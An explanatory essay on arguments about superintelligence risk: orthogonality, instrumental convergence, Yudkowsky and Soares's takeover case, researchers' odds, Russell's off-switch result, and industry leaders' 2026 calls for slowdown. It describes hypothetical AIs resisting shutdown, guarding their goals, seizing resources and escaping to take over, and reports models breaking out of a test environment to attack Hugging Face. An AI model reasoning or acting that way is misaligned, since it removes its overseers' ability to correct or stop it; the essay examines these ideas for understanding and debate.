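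The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, so he sees no contradiction in a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood the moral truth would feel moved to act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand morality in that way.

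In 1998, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, because he trusted greater minds to find worthier ones. Goertzel accepts the idea only in principle, arguing that engineers will not pick a mind at random. Bostrom agrees that it is only about what is possible, but he adds that a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare. This guess looks weaker now than it did in 2012, because developers now train models on human writing and can easily get one that talks sensibly about human welfare, though this doesn't show what the model would do with more power.

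Bostrom considers the possibility that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives and keep some of them after people enhanced it, but he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. Kurzweil expects a gradual merger instead of a copy, but his claim that AI "will be us" holds only if human values survive a similar enhancement.

### The chess robot and the paperclips

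The third step, instrumental convergence, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If the robot plans ahead, it has a reason to stop worried onlookers from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the reason could be. Suppose the robot expects to win V games if it stays on, and that there is a probability p that someone will unplug it before it plays any of them. If it could remove that risk at a cost of c games, it would do so whenever

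c < p × V

Suppose an AI's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it would win 100,000 more if it stayed on. To eliminate a 1 percent chance of being unplugged, it would give up as many as 1,000 of those wins. Its goal gives no weight to harming the person who might unplug it.

Omohundro derives other "drives" in the same way. The chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would have reason to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors, and to break into computers to get more computing power for its searches. It would also try to improve its own design. He thinks such a robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

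Bostrom gives a similar list of subgoals that would help an AI achieve almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because people file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Pinker and Andreessen reject this reasoning on the grounds that machines have no evolved urges, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI to have any.

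The best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As Burden describes it, the machine works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop its overseers from interfering. Limiting the number of paperclips may not help. A machine told to make a million and then shut down could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on acquiring resources to keep checking. Bostrom makes the same point with a target of 32 paperclips, provided the machine can use the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about.

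That condition assumes a machine that pursues even the last fraction of a percent of its goal. Burden observes that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, don't behave like this, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. The example illustrates what a single-minded maximiser might do, but gives little idea of how likely engineers are to build one.

Bostrom's other example, the machine that calculates pi, does not depend on an absurdly literal reading of instructions. Such a machine might help people for years because cooperation got it more digits. If it could ever get more digits by destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Goertzel could not rule out such a turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely.

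### Whether one machine could get far ahead

Bostrom's fourth step concerns speed. In the book he treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom defines optimisation power as the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance does not rise as fast as optimisation power, the system could quickly get well ahead of its competitors. Bostrom does not rule out a slow transition.

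Brundage reports two objections. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so it can't be improved in any one place, and no single project could plausibly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace studied how funding, a rough measure of effort, affected progress in various technologies, and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding sped it up. Her finding weakens the formula, although the effect of funding human researchers may be a poor guide to what thousands of copies of a machine researcher could do.

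The accelerationists also reject this step, saying that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. Bostrom had already conceded in 2012 that powerful rivals would complicate his conclusions in ways nobody fully understood. But a balance of power among AIs protects people only if some of those AIs act in people's interests.

Moravec and Sutton could accept every step of the argument before the last and still object to calling the outcome catastrophic, because they think machines might be worthy successors to humanity. Most safety researchers answer that a machine built only to make paperclips or calculate digits of pi would be a very poor successor, whatever one thinks of machines succeeding humans in general.

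Brundage thought that Bostrom had shown people could no longer ignore the danger, but that he had offered few concrete proposals for dealing with it. Those who accept the argument have since disagreed about how likely the catastrophe is and what would prevent it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the most pessimistic. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was to help humanity achieve "death with dignity". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

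They don't forecast when this will happen. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, explains that they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule as it does. They think it is a hard call when superintelligence will arrive and how it will kill people, but an easy call that it will kill them.

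Safety researchers first argue that training does not let engineers set a system's goals. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well on its training tasks, and nobody can tell what its goals are by examining those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that engineers grow these systems rather than craft them. They also argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks tends to make it behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win.

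Some safety researchers compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate food rich in energy, since they were more likely to survive and have children. People now love ice cream, which is rich in fat and sugar, but it would have been hard to predict that they would like it frozen. They also use contraception, even though natural selection favoured people who had more children. A company that trains an AI to be helpful might likewise get a system with some stranger goal that happened to produce helpful behaviour in training. When the system had more options, it might find a way to satisfy that goal that didn't require people.

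Their second argument is that people could not recover from the first failure. Engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting it, but the methods have to work the first time the AI is able to do both. Spacecraft engineers have a similar problem, because they can only approximate the Martian atmosphere on Earth, but they could build another spacecraft after they lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

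One reply is that engineers could watch for signs of trouble and switch the system off early. Adler feels that some such scheme ought to add protection, but points out that it would itself have to work the first time.

### Three questions the book leaves open

The journalist Jakub Kraus thinks this case is incomplete. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer all three, partly in a long online supplement.

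Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to designing space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, in which small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead. He says that AI companies, unlike evolution, have many engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes. He also hopes that AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

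This last claim seems too strong. People can often check a solution that they could not have found, as they do in mathematics. But no one has a comparable way to check that a machine will behave well in new situations, so their worry is still reasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and compare it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. Kraus answers that companies could guard their models and biological laboratories better, and use cheaper AI systems to monitor the powerful ones. He adds that new weapons might take a long time to develop, a point close to Kelly's about experiments, and that there might be billions of other capable AI agents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to make deals with one another and leave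 people out, since nobody would know how to steer them either. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent this, so who would win depends partly on how well the agents are aligned.

Kraus's last question is about the years before superintelligence. Three chapters of the book are about Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. Kraus finds this combination implausible. By November 2026, AI developers were testing their models, though perhaps not adequately, and prominent scientists were warning large audiences.

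Kraus also doubts that there will be a sudden jump from AIs weak enough to study safely to AIs strong enough to take over. If progress is gradual, researchers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Gradual progress would help because each system would resemble the one before, but it would not remove the problem entirely. A system that can't win a conflict has a reason to cooperate that a stronger one may lack.

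### Researchers who give odds

Many safety researchers accept much of this reasoning but not its certainty. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he now thinks the central difficulty is that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. He compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

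The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

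Christiano put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the companies slowed down. These figures are consistent, because an even chance over three years amounts to about 21 percent a year if the risk is constant, and he expects much of the risk to come later.

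In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10 percent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger judged the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). But he agreed with Coxon and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

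| Researcher | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | About 50% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Bengio, 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | None given | About 20% |
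| Yudkowsky, by 2025 | AI kills the journalist Kevin Roose | None given | 99.5% |

Averaging these numbers would make no sense, because they refer to different events over different periods. They are considered guesses by people who know the technology well, since there are no past cases to calculate from. Such people can all be wrong at once, as most AI scientists probably were when they dismissed the subject in 2009. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence is easier to check because it has a deadline, though reaching that date without superintelligence would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

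Adler argues that exact figures hardly matter, because even a 1 or 2 percent chance that everyone will die is far too high if people can reduce it. This is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show which measures are worth taking. Some security experts doubt that extinction is the right focus. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that these experts think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

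Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about whether AI can help keep a superintelligence under control. Christiano thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of doing so. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this plan hopeless.

### Russell and the fixed objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, attributes the danger to a flaw in how people design AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that researchers have always built machines to achieve objectives that people specify. This is harmless while machines are weak, because people can correct a badly chosen objective. A superintelligence would pursue a mistaken objective so effectively that people might be unable to correct it. Russell proposes machines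 whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley showed in 2016 how such uncertainty could make a machine accept an off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an even chance of being worth 10 to its owner and an even chance of costing the owner 8. If it acts at once, the average result is 1. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. But if it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and prevent the bad one, for an average of 5. In general, where u is the value of the action to the owner and E means the average over the robot's uncertainty,

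E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The robot is therefore never worse off leaving the switch alone, as long as its owner chooses well and waiting has no downside. In Omohundro's example, by contrast, the robot was sure of its goal, so a person trying to unplug it could only get in the way.

An off switch is much harder to fit to a machine with a fixed goal. Burden describes work by Soares and colleagues on how much value the machine should place on being shut down. The machine will resist shutdown if the value is too low and try to make people shut it down if the value is too high. If the designers make it indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

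Russell's solution has limits too. Once the robot is certain what its owner wants, it no longer has a reason to wait, and it may be wrong. Owners also make bad choices, and a robot that accounts for this may expect better results from overruling them. Nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a language model, which gets its aims from training. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is the whole difficulty. Still, the result shows that a capable machine need not resist being switched off, which will be useful if engineers can learn to choose a machine's goals.

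Others have proposed different corrections. Omohundro wanted machines with cooperative goals, and laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. In 2025 Bengio, who has also given odds of catastrophe, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop an AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

Safety researchers have called for stronger restrictions as AI has improved. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the proposal was too weak, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt instead. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company within months.

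Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads could sign it easily because it did not commit them to any particular action.

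The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. This in effect put the burden of proof on the developers. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people far from the field, such as the political strategist Steve Bannon.

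In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Critics at the magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalize people who build today's AI. Any such law faces this difficulty, because banning only a finished superintelligence would come too late, and extending the ban to its forerunners may cover products that millions of people already use. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

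A law in one country would also leave the others free to continue, as Vinge pointed out in 1993. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty. Governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips, shut down research that could lead to superintelligence, and restrict the publication of methods that make training more efficient. Adler compares this to the control of nuclear weapons, on which the United States Department of Energy spends a few billion dollars a year. He expects the loss of AI's benefits to matter more than the money.

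Christiano's proposal is more limited. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies built something dangerous and then slowed down, a rival could steal their work and race ahead, a concern Vinge would have recognised. When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He made the proposal as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

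## Company leaders who promise superintelligence and warn of it

Several leaders of the industry that Christiano criticised had warned of superintelligence before they set out to build it. They share the futurists' hopes of abundance and long life, and they take much of their account of what could go wrong from the safety researchers. By the end of 2026, some had published essays in which they both promised cures for most diseases and asked for legal limits on their own work.

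### Sam Altman

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book and gave his own version of instrumental convergence, in which a machine wipes people out without wishing them ill, much as people wash their hands without hating bacteria.

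His view of progress was closer to Kurzweil's. He thought computing power and human-written programs were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would too, so development might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He would not guess whether this was ten or a hundred years away. In the second part of the post, he asked governments to monitor the work, require safeguards and fund groups that complied.

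Ten months later Altman co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others, as a non-profit that planned to share its research widely. An interviewer asked whether this might help someone do harm. Altman replied that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, which he thought safer than having one AI far more powerful than the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* sharply criticizes both of them for discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". Altman's earlier post had mostly been about a machine acting without a human user.

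By December 2017, when he published "The Merge", Sam Altman had adopted a view close to Kurzweil's idea that humans will merge with machines. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so merging was probably the best outcome for people. Otherwise, people might be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. He added that the world needed to coordinate and that this would take time.

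Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, does not mention the danger of extinction. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days"; three thousand days would be late 2032. He promised a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He also expected upheaval in the job market, and warned that without enough chips and energy, nations would fight over AI and mostly rich people would use it. He proposed building more of both, which OpenAI also needed.

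Altman returned to alignment in June 2025 with "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff had started but that people would experience it as a series of improvements that soon became routine. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. He gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run.

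Sam Altman's requests to government have changed more than his forecasts. In May 2023 he asked the United States Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

In July 2026, days after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He expected it to be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Riemer and Peter (2026), two business-school researchers at the University of Sydney, disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They pointed out that a language model's network is fixed once training ends, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. They said every improvement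 still requires training that people start.

They are right about any single model. But Good's argument requires only a machine that helps to design a better one, and AI companies say their models now do much of that work. Altman's claim is hard to assess because, if the singularity is gentle enough to feel like ordinary life, almost any advance can count as a sign that it has begun.

In an interview that September, excerpted in *Fortune*, Altman said he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had solved alignment well enough to keep training because "their model is a nice guy". He also asked whose values an AI should be aligned to when groups of people disagree. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

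### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel laureates. He thought these copies might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan.

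Amodei's promise is more careful than Kurzweil's. He accepted Kelly's point about "thinkism", that even a brilliant mind has to wait for experiments, data and the law. His estimate amounts to a tenfold speed-up, while Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to rise about a thousandfold within the century. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI and use it to spread the benefits.

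Amodei later explained that his earlier essay had pictured a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he discussed those risks: AI systems with bad aims, people who misuse them, concentrated power, lost jobs, and dangers nobody has thought of. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he opposed helping China's AI industry with advanced chips and wanted new laws to protect civil liberties in democracies.

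The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admired Amodei's openness but not his treatment of the safety researchers' main argument. Amodei had written that people who don't build AI every day misjudge how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this an appeal to authority and says Amodei should give readers his reasons for expecting instrumental convergence to fail. Amodei has a point, since today's models have surprised theorists, but if nobody can predict AI's behaviour from first principles, that also rules out predicting that it will be safe.

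Häggström also wanted a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone built a superintelligence. He feared that Amodei, who had ended his essay with "We have no time to lose", would go ahead without asking them.

Amodei's position on speed then changed within months. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

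His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had involved a swarm of agents that pursued their task fanatically and hacked unrelated targets. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

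His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei opposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, and he still thinks it made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now see from current models what can go wrong, he argues, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His reason for changing his mind is consistent, but it implies that slowing down becomes useful only once the systems are already dangerous.

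In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace for the whole field. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build more powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

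Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on the last belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from a safety point of view, complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei must believe that operational excellence and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy isn't worth that speedup if even the best company's practices are far from adequate.

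### Zuckerberg, Suleyman, Hassabis and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, makes the most hopeful case of the group. In his short July 2025 letter "Personal Superintelligence", he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He said rivals instead wanted a central system to automate all valuable work while people lived on handouts. He conceded that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He asked for little from government. His plan addresses the fear that a single owner would control superintelligence by spreading power among many people, but it assumes that each system will do what its user wants.

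Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft writes more about the danger. When he described his idea of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, he asked how anyone could contain or align a system that keeps getting smarter, and said that nobody had a reassuring answer. He also promised a helpful companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and abundant clean energy. As a safeguard, he proposes building systems with limited autonomy, mostly for particular fields. But a system confined to medicine is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Suleyman avoids part of the problem by redefining the word. Vinge expected rivals to build the unrestricted kind, and Suleyman also has to explain why they would not.

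Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg in 2010, now leads Google DeepMind. He used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He has the best evidence for the promise, since he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In 2025 he suggested that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and he has called for an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He has said he would support a slowdown if others joined it.

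Elon Musk has the longest public record of warnings. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and notes that he gave $10 million for research on the danger. He told US state governors in 2017 that they should regulate AI before it was too late, and in 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill. Yet he helped found OpenAI, and he launched xAI months after signing the 2023 call for a pause. He promises abundance and optional work, but he also expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors". His company Neuralink develops brain implants that he hopes will let people keep up.

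### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded 1,324.

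The signatories request the means to slow AI development but leave open whether anyone should use them, which made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, as Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta's response was less united. Its chief scientist signed the letter, and on the same day Zuckerberg said that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

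Amodei went further in his first essay, published on 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace over nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

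On 29 September Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a single page that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

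The leaders kept asking for more limits. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove that their safety measures worked before building more intelligent systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

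### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November the leaders disagreed over whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems, a question that arises only if alignment works. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand over some authority, and thought that in many cases it should. They argued that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and that the same could apply to any decision AI demonstrably makes better than people do.

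Mills collected earlier remarks in which Amodei seemed to lean this way. In February, Amodei had said that people should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024, he had imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to people. "Machines of Loving Grace" mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward in people. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

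Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it was extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed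 his earlier remarks.

His distinction covers most of those remarks, since driving and drug design are tasks. It covers the passage about distributing resources less easily, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He had offered that passage as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman agreed with him. The complaint is fair in one respect, since OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that take over more and more work. Castro finds that the leaders differ less in their stated positions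 than in their rhetoric.

People could also lose control without handing it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science because AI systems will have made them too complicated. A promise never to hand over authority would not prevent this, because it could result from thousands of separate decisions to let a machine do a job.

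### Why the same people promise and warn

Some of the leaders' behaviour could be explained by sincere belief, though that does not by itself explain why they hurry to build a technology they fear. Musk and Altman gave their warnings before OpenAI existed, when neither had a chatbot to promote. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. It is also consistent to think that a technology could cure cancer or kill everyone, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky have said much the same.

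The leaders explain this by pointing to competition. The July letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and they value the results as follows, with company A's score first.

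| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1 each, when they would score 3 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless there is a penalty for breaking it, so a company can reasonably ask the government to restrain every company, including itself.

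The numbers rest on the assumption that racing alone is the best result for the company that does it. A leader who thinks racing might kill everyone, himself included, should rate it lower. If racing alone is worth only 2, each company does best to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and reliable inspection may be enough to create that trust. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step because they would let outsiders verify a company's commitments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, doubts this would work without the force of law. He observes that supervisors can sit inside banks only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing will end up either outmatched or applying for jobs at the companies they inspect.

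Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Basu recounts that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

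James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in "The Politics Of Superintelligence", a December 2025 essay in *Noema*, that the leaders' prophecies, hopeful or fearful, are a form of politics. If people believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that only a few companies understand it, he says, they will let those companies decide how to manage it. Meanwhile they pay less attention to harms that are already happening, such as surveillance, biased automated decisions and worse conditions for workers.

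O'Sullivan explains well how companies can profit from talk of doom. He is less convincing if he means that profit is the only motive for it, because Hinton left Google before giving his warnings and Yudkowsky wants to shut the industry down. His question about who gets to decide is a good one even if the danger is real, and Häggström, who takes the danger very seriously, asks it too.

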